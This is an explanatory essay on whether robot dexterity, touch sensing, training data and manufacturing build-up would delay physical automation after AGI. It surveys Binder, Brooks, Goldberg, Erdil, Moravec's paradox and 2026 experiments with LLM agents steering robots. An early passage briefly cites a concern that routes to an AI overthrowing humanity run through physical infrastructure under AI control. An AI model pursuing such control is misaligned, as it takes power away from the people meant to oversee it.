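# Whether robot dexterity and control would remain a bottleneck after AGI

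## What the question is and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI that can do the work people do. Most discussion of it concerns desk work such as writing, programming, research and management. Researchers disagree about whether such an AI could also do physical work by controlling robots. Some expect capable robots to follow AGI within a few years. Others think problems with robot hands, touch, training data and reliability would delay them for much longer, perhaps for decades.

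The answer matters because an AI that reasons well but has no capable machines still depends on people. It can design a power station, but people have to pour the foundations, pull the cable and replace the pump when it fails. People also have to load, carry and repair weapons. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Damon Binder, 2026) observes that governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and argues that this need has supported political accountability. Machines that did the work and the fighting would remove that need. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, 2025), a rough research note, raises the related worry that many of the routes by which AI could overthrow humanity go through new physical infrastructure under AI control. If capable robots arrived long after AGI, people could still withhold their labour and military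 service in the meantime.

### What counts as AGI

AGI here means an AI able to do essentially all work that a person can do remotely, at a competitive cost. The test is roughly whether a firm could give it a task, as it would a contractor in another city, and get competent work back. The definition includes cost because an AI that matched an engineer at a hundred times the salary would replace hardly anyone. Binder, whose definition also requires competitive cost, judged in August 2026 that current systems were not close to AGI and said that his own attempts to automate his job had failed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a similar threshold, which is the ability to do the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including projects that take months.

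Other definitions include physical skill, which changes the question. The newsletter Second Thoughts used one of these and claimed that highly capable robots would follow "within a few years at most" once AI could handle most knowledge work. A reader pointed out that more than a quarter of US GDP comes from industries that rely heavily on physical labour, so AGI in this sense depended a great deal on the claim about robots. The author replied that robot hardware and software were already improving, the software with the same techniques that had worked for language models. The author also argued that AI that did knowledge work would probably speed up robotics research, and that investment would increase sharply once general-purpose robots seemed within reach. The author then conceded that all of this was handwaving.

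If the definition of AGI includes physical work, capable robots cannot lag behind AGI, because nobody could declare AGI until the robots worked. The disagreement is then about when AGI will arrive.

The narrower definition also has an unclear boundary, because people already operate machines from a distance. Binder's examples are the manipulators that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, the remote-controlled submersibles that build structures under water, and surgery. If operating these machines counts as remote work, an AGI can by definition operate a robot about as well as a person at the controls.

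This definition requires less dexterity than it seems to. Rodney Brooks's 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* quotes his colleague Benjie Holson on the equipment that robotics groups use to record training data. Holson guesses from videos that it is precise to between one and three centimetres. It has no good standard way to pass forces back to the operator, and nothing close to the touch sensing of a human hand. Surgical systems are much more precise, but they are made for one kind of job. So the definition guarantees only rather clumsy handling across most tasks, and it leaves open how long it would take to get from there to the skill of a person in the room.

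### How a robot picks up a cup

To lift a cup of water off a table, a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper has to sense, decide, move, register contact and correct. It repeats this loop many times a second until the cup is in the air.

The robot senses with cameras and joint sensors. The camera captures an image of the table, and the joint sensors measure the angle of each joint, so the system has data on where the cup and its own arm are.

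A program called the control policy then turns these readings into a command for the motors. Brooks, whose companies built robots including the Roomba vacuum cleaner, gives the definition most of the field uses, in which a policy maps current sensor readings to a specific action for the robot to take right now. For most industrial arms, engineers have had to write out every motion in advance. In newer systems the policy is usually a neural network trained on examples. In some systems, which Binder describes, language models supply high-level control, which here would mean picking out the cup and not the vase beside it, while networks trained on recordings of human operators handle the fine movements of the arm and fingers.

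The command goes to the actuators, the devices that turn a control signal into physical motion or force. In a typical robot joint, the actuator is an electric motor with gears. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) explains that a motor spins fast but produces little turning force, so a set of gears called a reducer trades speed for force, which lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid robot typically contains 20 to 40 reducers, one at each major joint.

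The camera is enough to guide the arm until the fingers touch the cup. Then the gripper hides part of the cup, and the image shows very little about how hard the fingers are pressing. People sense this through their skin. Brooks describes nerve endings in human fingers that detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Most grippers have little or no such sensing, so the control policy has to rely on the image and perhaps the load on the motors.

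If the cup is fuller than it looked and starts to slide, the policy has to command a tighter grip, but not one that would crush a paper cup. People are good at this. Brooks cites Roland Johansson, who has studied human touch for decades at Umeå University in Sweden, on how people estimate the force an object will need from what it seems to be made of, and adapt quickly when the estimate is wrong. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, notes that for a robot, an inaccuracy of less than a millimetre can make the difference between carrying a glass of water and dropping it.

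Brooks doubts that a loop of this sort, which turns sensor readings directly into actions, is the right thing to train. He suggests that people seem to follow a plan for the whole task and use touch to adjust how they carry it out. If he is right, a robot would need to learn the plans as well as the reactions.

Manipulation means handling objects, including grasping, moving and assembling them, so it covers everything the arm did to the cup. Dexterity, which is more demanding, is the ability to manipulate varied objects with fine control of position and force. Brooks recalls that by 1961 Heinrich Ernst, a doctoral student at MIT, had a computer-controlled arm picking up blocks and stacking them. An arm that lifts the same cup from the same spot all day does similar work and needs little dexterity. The task becomes difficult when the cup may be china or paper, wet, upside down, or behind another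 object.

If the cup is in the next room, the robot also needs locomotion, which means moving its body on legs, wheels, tracks or rotors. Success at locomotion is weak evidence of skill at manipulation. Goldberg reports that training in simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but is notoriously unreliable for handling objects.

In teleoperation, a person at a distance decides how the robot moves. The operator watches through the robot's cameras, or from across the room, and steers the arm with a headset, hand controllers or a second arm that the robot copies. Companies use this to get work done and to produce training data. Goldberg compares it to puppetry because the operator painstakingly chooses every motion as the robot folds a towel again and again. The system stores the video and the position of every motor.

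Teleoperation also helps to locate a fault. If a person at the controls can lift the cup with a given arm, the arm is good enough for that job and the control policy needs work. A failure is harder to interpret, because the arm may be too crude or the operator may be struggling without being able to feel what the arm touches.

### The delay in dispute

Two kinds of delay could separate AGI from a world in which robots do most physical work. The design delay is the time it takes after AGI to learn which robots to build and how to control them. It covers inventing better hands and sensors, collecting training data, and testing whether a robot still works across many different kitchens. The build-up delay is the time it takes to manufacture enough robots once the designs and control policies exist. Denain and Rivière estimate that a new factory takes six to nine months to build in China under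 heavy demand, and two years or more in most Western countries. They think a surge in demand at the end of 2027 could clearly raise the output of humanoids from about 16,000 in 2025 to an annual rate of 1.5 to 3 million by the end of 2030.

The dispute is about the design delay, whose length depends on when AGI arrives. In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks forecasts that deployable robot dexterity will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. His older forecasts, which he revisited in 2026 in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, have dexterous robot hands generally available no earlier than 2030 and by 2040 "(I hope!)". Binder remarks that no one knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or in 2050. These dates allow a wide range of delays. If AGI arrives in 2030 and hands are still poor in 2036, the design delay is more than six years.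 If good hands are on sale by 2040 and AGI arrives in 2050, hands cause no delay. These calculations assume that AGI does nothing to speed up the development of hands, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

### Who expects what

Binder expects robots to follow AGI quickly. He argues that an AI that can do every remote job can also operate a robot, and that the machinery it would need is relatively straightforward to build.

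Brooks, Goldberg and Ege Erdil expect machines' physical skill to lag for a long time, though none of them claims that machines will never catch up. Brooks argues that nobody has the technology to capture, store and replay touch, and Goldberg that most of the data needed to train robots does not exist. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) argues that evolution has had far longer to perfect perception and movement than abstract reasoning.

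Davidson and Hadshar expect people directed by AI to do the physical work that robots can't yet do. These workers would wear cameras and microphones and receive advice from AI in real time. Fully autonomous robot factories would come later.

Davidson and Hadshar's proposal is compatible with either a short or a long lag, since it mainly concerns how much would be lost to a lag. They still think physical tasks will be automated after cognitive ones, partly because data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. The sharper disagreement is between Binder and those who expect a long lag, though the two sides are answering slightly different questions.

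Brooks and Goldberg write about present methods, not about a world with AGI. Brooks criticizes the plan, which he attributes to the robot makers Figure and Tesla, to teach humanoids manual skills from video of people doing the tasks. When a reader suggested that robots could be useful even at half of human speed, he replied that the current approaches would not be able to learn the tasks at all. Goldberg's figure of 100,000 years for a general-purpose robot applies only "at current data-collection rates", and he accepts that training on large amounts of data will eventually produce such robots. *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026), an interview, discusses the same shortage of real-world data.

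Neither argument accounts for an enormous supply of AI engineers working on touch sensors, simulators and better ways to collect data, so we cannot assume that their timescales would hold after AGI. This does not refute the arguments, because somebody would still have to build each new sensor, press it against real objects and wait to see how soon it wears out.

Erdil's argument applies more directly. He gives an order in which AI is likely to take over jobs. The abstract parts of scientific research, including AI research, come early, along with software engineering. The work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons comes later. But he does not estimate how many years the gap between the two groups would last once AI was doing the research.

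## The case that an AI able to do remote work could soon run robots

Binder argues that the gap would be short because people already operate machines remotely, and an AI that could do every remote job would have the abilities they use. Jobs as different as mechanical engineering and animation require real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning, so the AI would have to be good at all of these. With suitable actuators, it could then learn to run most machines. Binder compares it to a person at unfamiliar controls, who can usually manage within a few hours and gets good within months.

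Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, and programming each motion in advance was very expensive. Paying a person to operate an arm remotely was worthwhile only where nobody could be present. Binder concludes that the bottleneck has been good control rather than actuators, and that companies would find general-purpose robots worth building once AI supplied that control. Manufacturing the robots in quantity would take several years anyway, and he expects engineers, most of them AIs, to fix the design problems in that time.

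A reader could accept any one of these steps and reject the next.

### Whether remote work includes running machines

If operating a machine from a distance counts as remote work, the first conclusion is true by definition, but only at the clumsy standard of today's remote operators. Slow progress in robot control would then delay AGI itself rather than cause a long gap after it.

Companies would probably judge whether AGI had arrived by how well it did office work, since nearly all remote jobs are office jobs. The claim about robots is therefore a prediction that abilities learned on desk work would carry over to moving objects. Binder considers it logically possible for an AI to automate programming and paperwork and still be unable to run a machine, but he thinks the technology is unlikely to develop that way because remote work as a whole is so varied and hard.

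That reply is stronger for some abilities than for others. An engineer designing a gearbox on a screen has to reason about space, but she can take an hour and check the result with software, while someone catching a package as it slips has a fraction of a second. *In good hands* (2024), an article on robot dexterity, points to everyday handling that requires a response within milliseconds, such as stopping a knife just before it cuts into the table. Few desk jobs give practice at reacting this quickly. Binder answers that a fast enough model, or a smaller network working under a large one, could react in time.

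He also considers the know-how of skilled tradespeople, which they often cannot put into words. Remote workers depend on unspoken knowledge too, so an AGI would need some way to acquire it, and could then copy what it had learned to any number of machines. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives a harder case in a debate with METR's Ajeya Cotra (Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*). Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra replies that AI companies would already have trained systems on this knowledge, because automating the work is profitable, or that the AI would be quick enough at trial and error to recover it. Lee's example suggests that an AGI could take a long time to learn such work if nobody had recorded what the workers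 knew, though it does not show that an AGI would be unable to learn it.

### How well today's AI carries over to robots

In 2026 several research groups tested the prediction by connecting robots to AI systems built for programming and office work. *VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code and Codex, two agents that write and run software, and gave them no robot training. The agent looked at images of the scene and moved a virtual gripper on the screen until its position seemed right. It then told a simple controller to move the robot's gripper to that position, looked at the result and chose the next position. The researchers adapted this set-up from an interface that people had used to steer robots, so the AI was doing much the same job as a human remote operator.

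The six simulated tasks included turning a stove knob, opening a drawer, fitting a square nut over a square peg and arranging seven blocks by colour. Hu and colleagues ran each task from ten starting positions. Codex succeeded 38% of the time with the weakest of three OpenAI models, 73% with a stronger one and 100% with GPT-6 Astra. The Claude models showed a similar trend. The team also completed tasks with a real mobile robot.

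This result fits Binder's argument, since stronger general models did better even though the robot stayed the same and nobody trained the models to move it. But the tasks did not require speed. Blocks and drawers stay where they are while the agent thinks, and the researchers allowed up to an hour for most tasks, although successful attempts usually took far less. A conventional controller handled all the motion between the chosen positions. An earlier experiment has a similar limit. In *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, Tsui, Fang and Hwu (2026) ran an unmodified software-engineering agent on three sets of simulated tasks. Its success rate approached that of control policies trained on up to 100 demonstrations per task, though the agent and the policies received different information about the scene.

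*AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) examines the failures more closely, using attempts by GPT-6 Astra at 12 sets of manipulation tasks. Astra controlled the robot by writing numerical targets, such as a position for the gripper, and stated what each action should achieve. It also judged whether each action had worked. Relying on Astra to judge its own actions is a weakness, but its verdicts closely matched human judgements of 400 actions.

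Astra almost always acted on the object it had named. Only 0.2% of failed actions went wrong because the robot's movement contradicted the object, category or order in the stated aim. A bad plan carried out faithfully would not count, so this figure is little evidence of how good the plans were. Most failures came from physical contact. The most common problem in general handling was grasping an object and keeping hold of it. In tasks with tightly fitting parts it was lining them up, and in cluttered scenes it was hitting things by accident.

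Du and colleagues found that the model later corrected 57.7% of the failures they analysed, and that half of all successful attempts included at least one mistake. It recovered less often from bad alignment than from a bad grasp. So an AI without robot training can usually tell what it is supposed to move and notice when something has gone wrong. It has the most trouble at the moment of contact, the part of the job that desk work prepares it for least.

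*VLM4VLA* (2026) offers some evidence that skill with images and text does not carry over easily to robot control. The researchers took open models that handle images and text and turned them into networks that output robot motions directly. They found a clear gap between the two kinds of model, especially in the part that processes images, and suspect that describing a scene and controlling an arm require different things. This does not contradict the results with Codex and Astra, because those systems chose targets and left the movement to a controller. But it means Binder's claim is better supported for slow work, where an AI can stop and look, than for fast work with the fingers.

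None of these models is an AGI. The failures therefore indicate where the difficulty lies, not how much of it would remain.

### Which tasks need a body

An AI that could run robots well would still need suitable robots for each kind of work, so Binder next asks what the work consists of. He limits the question to an economy devoted to physical production, which could do without waiters and lawyers. He chooses this limit because physical production is what it would take to make more robots, chips, power stations and weapons.

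To find the jobs it would need, he uses US input-output tables, in which the government records what each industry buys from every other. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his 2026 series on growth after AGI, Binder sets out the calculation. Let x be the list of what each industry produces in a year, and let g be the rate at which the economy grows. If people consume nothing and the economy exports nothing, then

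x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here Ax is the goods that industries use up in production, such as the steel in a car. Dx is the replacement of worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment needed for growth. Solving for the highest sustainable growth rate g also gives the mix of industries that achieves it. With current production methods and plant operating hours, an economy with this mix would double in about 1.2 years. Construction would rise from 4.7% of output to 19.5%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

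Binder then uses O*NET, a US database of occupations and the activities each involves, to find what workers in those industries do. He weights each activity by the number of people who perform it and sorts the activities by what a machine would need to do them.

| Kind of task | Share of labour | What would replace the worker |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded, or possible remotely | More than half | AI without a body |
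| Operating a machine | 6% | Sensors on the machine, with AI at the controls |
| Perception, such as reading instruments | 8% | Fixed sensors, or drones and walking robots that carry them |
| Movement and dexterity | 33% | Robot arms, mobile robots and some roughly human-shaped machines |

The remote tasks are mostly routine records, paperwork and coordination. For machine operation, Binder can point to Waymo's driverless taxis, which operate in more than ten US cities, and to the driverless trucks that mines increasingly use. These systems are costly to extend, since Waymo has to map each new city and adapt its software. Binder thinks an AI with human-level intelligence would make that preparation unnecessary.

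The input-output tables and worker counts are public data, but the sorting is Binder's own judgement, and the result depends heavily on how the categories are defined. In *Gross and fine manipulation*, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics counts a truck driver's use of a steering wheel and a graphic designer's use of a mouse as working with the hands, and it includes typing in fine manipulation. By these definitions, much office work needs hands. Binder's categories suit his question better, because an AI can send a steering command without gripping a wheel. O*NET also separates skill at adjusting a machine's controls from skill at handling objects. But no official statistic confirms that a third of the work needs movement and dexterity.

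His weights are also based on numbers of people and activities, not hours. If a mechanic spends most of the week on one difficult kind of repair, the method gives that repair too little weight. It could also overstate the importance of a difficult task that people seldom do.

### Factories, building sites and repairs

Factory jobs make up about half of the hands-on work, field work 32%, and maintenance and repair the other 18%. Binder expects factories to be easiest, because their owners control the building, the parts and the order the parts arrive in. Companies have already installed millions of robot arms, but they mostly use them for long runs of identical work, because setting up an arm for a new job can cost several times as much as the arm. An AGI could plan the motions itself and change them as needed. A routine that worked 99.9% of the time would be good enough if the AI noticed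 and handled the failures.

People still do the factory jobs that vary, such as picking parts out of a bin or packing goods of different shapes. Binder's evidence that existing machines could do much of this work comes from recordings of people teleoperating robots. The recordings show a wide range of light household and tabletop tasks, usually done with grippers much simpler than a hand. They include little tool use or forceful work, and Binder is not sure whether the machines can't do such work or the researchers weren't interested in it.

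Factories already have special equipment for some of the missing tasks. An automatic screwdriving station can detect a crooked screw from its resistance to turning, although a person typically still loads the parts. The clearest exception is the wire harness, a branching bundle of cables that workers assemble almost entirely by hand. Machines cut, strip and crimp the wires, but none can lay out a complete harness, because the cables bend in ways that are hard to predict.

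Field work takes place outdoors, where ground and weather vary. On building sites, machines already do most of the heavy work, from digging foundations to lifting steel, but people still join buried pipes, tie reinforcing bars and guide hanging beams into place. Binder sketches robots that could take over these tasks, including a boom lift with arms in place of the workers' basket. Nobody sells a general machine for this work. Binder attributes this to the lack of a controller clever enough to run one, and regards developing the machine itself as ordinary engineering.

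Binder acknowledges that this part of the argument is incomplete. A rigorous assessment would grade each construction task, from already demonstrated to truly hard, and look for other building methods for the hard ones. He has not done this, and the omission matters because construction would be the largest industry in the economy he describes. His verdict on construction is a reasonable impression from someone who has looked at the work, but further study could change it a good deal.

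Maintenance, repair and installation make up only about 6% of the labour but are the hardest part. Faults vary, and the worker may have to reach past other things in the room. Binder argues that much of the difficulty is diagnosis, which an AGI could do. A robot would still have to get to the fault, but he thinks roughly human-shaped machines could manage most of these jobs because engineers laid out existing equipment for people.

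Binder's best evidence here is thin. Remote operators have steered a household humanoid through loading a dishwasher and folding laundry, but in these demonstrations it never uses a power tool or frees a rusted bolt. Binder attributes this to what companies have chosen to build, since industrial arms already lift more than two tonnes. He is less sure about robots handling stiff cable, and least sure about them working by touch on parts that are out of sight, such as a connector behind a flange. He thinks it doesn't matter for most industrial work that robot hands are generally worse than human hands.

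### Redesigning the work

Much of the remaining difficulty could disappear if engineers changed the work to suit robots. Production requires dexterity partly because its designers assumed that workers would have hands. A person has to grip a welding torch and pull its trigger, but a robot arm can carry the torch as a fixed attachment, so Binder sees no need for robots to copy the human grip.

Larger changes could move difficult jobs to easier places. With prefabrication, workers or robots assemble equipment in a factory and deliver it in large units. Data centres and other sites can already receive whole power rooms, tested before delivery, that a crew only has to set down and connect. Replaceable modules, which airlines and data centres already use, move repairs in a similar way. When a part fails, a robot replaces the unit that contains it, and the repair happens later on an open bench.

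Engineers can also design fittings that robots can handle easily. When a pump fails in a crowded plant, a mechanic might have to crawl behind it and find the bolts by feel. If the pump sat on a frame facing an open aisle, a robot could slide it out. Metal pins would guide the new pump into position, and couplings that a machine can close would connect the pipes. The robot would need to reach the frame and pull, but would need little finger dexterity. Builders of undersea equipment already use connectors of this kind because divers and submersibles also struggle with fine manipulation.

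Lee is much more doubtful than Binder about robots, but in Cotra and Lee he grants that cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could probably do most tasks, even if people had to give the world's machines "bigger knobs".

Redesign helps most in new plants, and an economy that doubled every year or two would soon consist mainly of new plants. But it would help less early on, because the first generation of robots would have to come from existing mines, smelters and power stations, whose pumps and cables are already in place. New designs also take time. Somebody has to develop the coupling, test whether it leaks after a winter outdoors, and persuade suppliers to adopt it. Binder does not estimate how long this would take across hundreds of industries.

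Some work would remain hard to automate even with better control and redesign. Binder guesses, without a calculation, that a few percent of tasks would be impossible to automate if everything had to run without people today. These would include working by feel in places the worker cannot see, routing loose cables and the most dexterous handling. Robots could do a larger share of tasks, but only awkwardly, with equipment that suits people. He expects both groups to shrink as sensors improve and new plants replace old ones, with human workers filling in meanwhile.

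### Whether design could keep pace with manufacturing

Binder argues that the design delay would add little time, because companies could keep improving the robots while building up the robot workforce. They would send out a range of imperfect robots, the AIs running them would report exactly what went wrong, and the next batch would be better. He gives no figure in years for the delay.

How much time this allows depends on the build-up. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the build-up for the US economy, divided into 71 industries. In the model, a planner directs investment towards the industries that limit growth while keeping consumption at today's level. Binder uses energy production as a rough measure of the size of the economy, since everything requires energy and its production is slow to expand. Energy production doubles in 4.3 years if plants keep their present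 hours, or in 2.4 years if they run around the clock. Allowing for the time to build new plants raises the second figure to about four years. The number of robots passes 20 million at around the same time.

The design delay is hard to fit into these four years because the model assumes that robots and AIs replace workers in every industry from the first day. Binder acknowledges that a real economy might need an initial period before growth took off, but attributes this mainly to investors' habits and construction methods. If no robot could fit out a power station until the third year, people would have to do it or the station would have to wait. Other work, including making steel, motors and standard arms, could go ahead in the meantime. Design and manufacture would therefore partly overlap, but the first doubling would still take longer than in the model.

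The growth figures are not evidence that robots would be capable, because the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that dexterity problems would be "straightforwardly solvable" given advanced AI. Binder tries to defend that assumption with the task breakdown. Somebody who reposted Fin Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on a discussion forum objected that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. That is a fair criticism of the growth model, but less fair of the task breakdown, which does bear on likelihood, though mostly through Binder's own judgement of what machines could do.

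The robot numbers are uncertain too. As a check, Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that humanoid production could plausibly reach 5 to 15 million a year in 2030 if demand surged strongly. Denain and Rivière, writing for Epoch, warn that output cannot grow much faster than current trends until new factories open. Past surges, such as mobilisation in the Second World War, sped up production growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Denain and Rivière are unsure whether those cases are too optimistic or too pessimistic a guide to robots. A slower build-up would give designers more time, so the design delay would matter less, but the robots would also arrive later.

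Lee expects much longer delays. In Cotra and Lee, he estimates that it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a working prototype with all the relevant human abilities to 100 million or a billion robots that are cheap and easy to repair. In Binder's model, the number of robots reaches hundreds of millions in eight years if plants run around the clock. Lee is generalising from self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots. Six years before the debate, it seemed to him that delivery robots would soon be everywhere, but by the time of the debate they still weren't. Small profits and a limited supply of engineers may partly explain why these technologies spread slowly, and an AGI could change both.

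His point about wear is harder to answer. A robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. Binder's plan to deploy robots and correct them works quickly when a fault appears in the first hour, as a bad grasp usually does. But when a joint fails only after two years, several million robots can be built with it before anyone learns that it needs a new design.

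## Moravec's paradox as a reason to expect a lag

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was "comparatively easy" to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but "difficult or impossible" to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this Moravec's paradox, and people who expect a long lag often appeal to it. It suggests that Binder is wrong to assume that an AI good enough for every remote job could soon learn to run robots.

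### What Moravec saw

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalls how researchers discovered the problem. By the mid-1960s, programs could prove theorems and solve calculus problems. In the early 1970s, groups at MIT and Stanford attached cameras and robot arms to their computers. The reasoning programs did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, Carnegie Mellon University had built two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level, while the best machine for moving ordinary chess pieces was complex and unreliable.

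Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Human ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain became very efficient at both. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are not very good at it. People don't notice how hard the older skills are because everyone has them. So the longer a skill has been evolving, the harder it should be to reproduce in a machine.

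Moravec also tried to measure the gap between computers and people. He estimated from the retina's nerve circuits that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match one retina and ten trillion to match a whole brain. He judged the average computer of 1991 to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal at chess and theorem-proving, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

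But Moravec thought faster computers would close most of the gap. He predicted that robots able to manipulate most objects would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and robots that also reasoned like people in the 2030s. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec (1998) admitted that household robots had failed to appear and blamed a lack of customers for the first machines. He still hoped for multipurpose robots by 2010.

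That forecast was wrong because robots lacked something other than computing power. A single H100, a chip that AI companies use, now does far more than ten trillion calculations a second, yet robots still fumble with cups.

### Erdil's reconstruction

Erdil thinks algorithms are what robotics still lacks. He accepts much of Moravec's explanation but says the age of a skill can't fully explain how hard it is for machines, because basic communication is also old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. His own explanation starts with how much information evolution could pass on.

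The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells. At one byte each, a record of their strengths would fill 100 terabytes. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, which Erdil puts at 400 megabytes. Two bits per pair would give about 750 megabytes, but either figure is more than a hundred thousand times smaller than 100 terabytes. Genes can therefore specify the brain's general layout, the way it learns, and some instincts, but not each connection. On this view, evolution was a search for a good way to build and train a neural network, and the training itself happens during each person's life.

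Erdil then estimates how much computation that training takes. Each synapse fires between 1 and 100 times a second, and he counts a firing as roughly one arithmetic operation. That gives the brain between 1e14 and 1e16 operations a second, where 1e14 means a 1 followed by 14 zeros. A person has lived for about a billion seconds, or 1e9, by the age of 30:

(1e14 to 1e16 operations per second) × 1e9 seconds = 1e23 to 1e25 operations

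AI developers already use this much computation. Erdil (2025) notes in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that the largest training runs had passed 1e24 operations about two years earlier. AI systems also learn from much more data than any person sees. If their algorithms were as efficient as the brain's, they would be superhuman at every task. They weren't, so Erdil concludes that the brain has better algorithms, but only for some tasks. For example, many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and answer questions about them, which no person can do.

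He expects the brain's best algorithms to serve skills that are both old and valuable for survival and reproduction. Natural selection has had time to improve old skills, and small improvements spread when a skill is valuable. Seeing and controlling the body meet both conditions. Communication is old, but an animal gains little from being good at it when the others around it are bad at it. The reasoning that separates people from chimpanzees is too recent. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a 2026 paper, similarly argues that chess isn't computationally hard and that people play it badly because their survival never depended on it.

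The inference from a small genome to a superior learning algorithm is less certain than the arithmetic. *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* (Zador, 2019) argues that the genome encodes most animal behaviour in compressed form, so that animals start life with highly structured brains and learn very quickly without relying on clever learning algorithms. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of spiders that build webs and whales that swim soon after birth, and uses artificial networks to study how a small genome could specify the complicated circuits that such abilities require.

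Erdil allows for instincts, so the disagreement is only about degree, but it matters for robots. If the brain's advantage comes mainly from how it learns, engineers have to discover a learning algorithm, but if much of it comes from wiring present at birth, they might get a similar head start by training a network on broad data before deploying it. Companies already know how to do that where the data exist.

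### Judging difficulty by how much people differ

Nobody can directly measure how much natural selection has improved a skill, so Erdil suggests looking at how much people with the same amount of training differ at it. Where selection has been strong for a long time, he expects nearly everyone to have a good design and differ little. Genes don't give one person a metabolism ten times as efficient as another's, but he thinks they could easily make one mathematician ten times as productive as another. So the further the best people are ahead of the median person at a task, the sooner AI should be able to do it.

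This would also explain why the paradox surprises people. They call a task hard when experts are far better at it than they are, so chess seems harder than picking up a cup.

Erdil uses this reasoning to forecast that the jobs of mechanics, plumbers and surgeons will be automated later than those of researchers and programmers. He also expects AI to take over writing, digital art and parts of senior management relatively early. Working in person is not enough to protect a job. Teachers and pharmacists usually work in person, but their work doesn't make complex demands on perception or movement.

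When Erdil's essay appeared on a discussion forum, a reader objected that people differ hugely in some physical skills. Hardly anyone could match an Olympic gymnast or a professional basketball player, however long they trained. Another reader replied that the rule was meant for things humans have always done, such as walking and running. The best runners finish a marathon in about two hours, and an ordinary 30-year-old could walk it in about nine, which is 4.5 times as long. An ordinary chess player given 4.5 times as long to think would still not beat the best.

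The reply works for running, but plumbing and surgery look more like gymnastics. They combine ancient control of the hands with techniques that are at most a few thousand years old, and we can't tell from Erdil's rule which part will be harder for a machine. Small differences between people can also have other causes. Muscles and lungs limit how fast anyone can run, however good the brain's algorithms are. Erdil treats the rule as one signal among many, which seems about right.

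*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applies the theory to the whole US labour market. Schaal had three language models score about 19,000 O*NET tasks on four factors: performance differences between people, the amount of training data, the need for unspoken knowledge, and the brain's algorithmic advantage. Maintenance, agriculture and construction scored as the least exposed to automation, and riggers and power-line repairers were among the lowest-scoring occupations. This is not an independent test of Erdil's forecast, because Schaal gave the models the theory's own criteria.

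The ranking is still awkward for Binder, because a rapid build-up of industry would need a great deal of construction and maintenance.

### Whether the paradox is true

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. He says a test would involve taking a sample of all tasks, rating how hard each one is for people and for AI, and plotting the results. In his view, researchers rely instead on striking examples they remember.

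Narayanan thinks Moravec's paradox reflects what AI researchers choose to work on and can't predict what will be hard for AI. Many tasks are easy for both people and computers, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, but researchers find them boring. Other tasks seem hard for both, such as predicting hit songs or reading undeciphered scripts, and serious researchers mostly leave them alone. The remaining tasks are either easy for people and hard for robots, such as soccer, or hard for people and easy for computers, such as searching the web. Anyone who looks only at these will conclude that people and computers have opposite strengths. The essay *Moravec's Paradox comes from the availability heuristic* makes the milder criticism that difficulty for people and difficulty for computers are poorly aligned rather than opposite.

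This is a good argument against the popular version of the paradox. It is weaker against Erdil, who doesn't claim that everything hard for people is easy for AI. His claim concerns skills that are both old and valuable, although nobody has tested it on a fair sample either. Robots still handle objects badly, but the criticism removes the reason to treat that fact as part of a general law, and so to expect it to last. Lambert (2023) made a related point in *Can robotics take off like GenAI?*, writing that the paradox "is based on observation, not theory".

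Computer vision is the most important counterexample. Seeing is very old and vital to survival, and it first convinced Moravec that computers were far too weak. In 1978 his lab's computer needed hours to match the views from a robot's two eyes, while human vision did vastly more every tenth of a second. Around 2012, computers became dramatically better at recognising objects because of deep learning, which trains large neural networks on examples, in this case using graphics chips. AI as Normal Technology points out that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas in the 1980s, before Moravec published his book. Narayanan concludes that dismissing the risks of a robotics breakthrough because the problem is hard is "false comfort".

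The example has limits. The final improvement was sudden, but it came more than thirty years after Moravec's experiments. Vision researchers could also collect photographs from the internet, while Lambert notes that people who want robot data usually have to make it. And better recognition did not produce capable machines straight away. Waymo was testing cars on public roads before the breakthrough, and driverless cars took many more years to become common enough that people argued about banning them.

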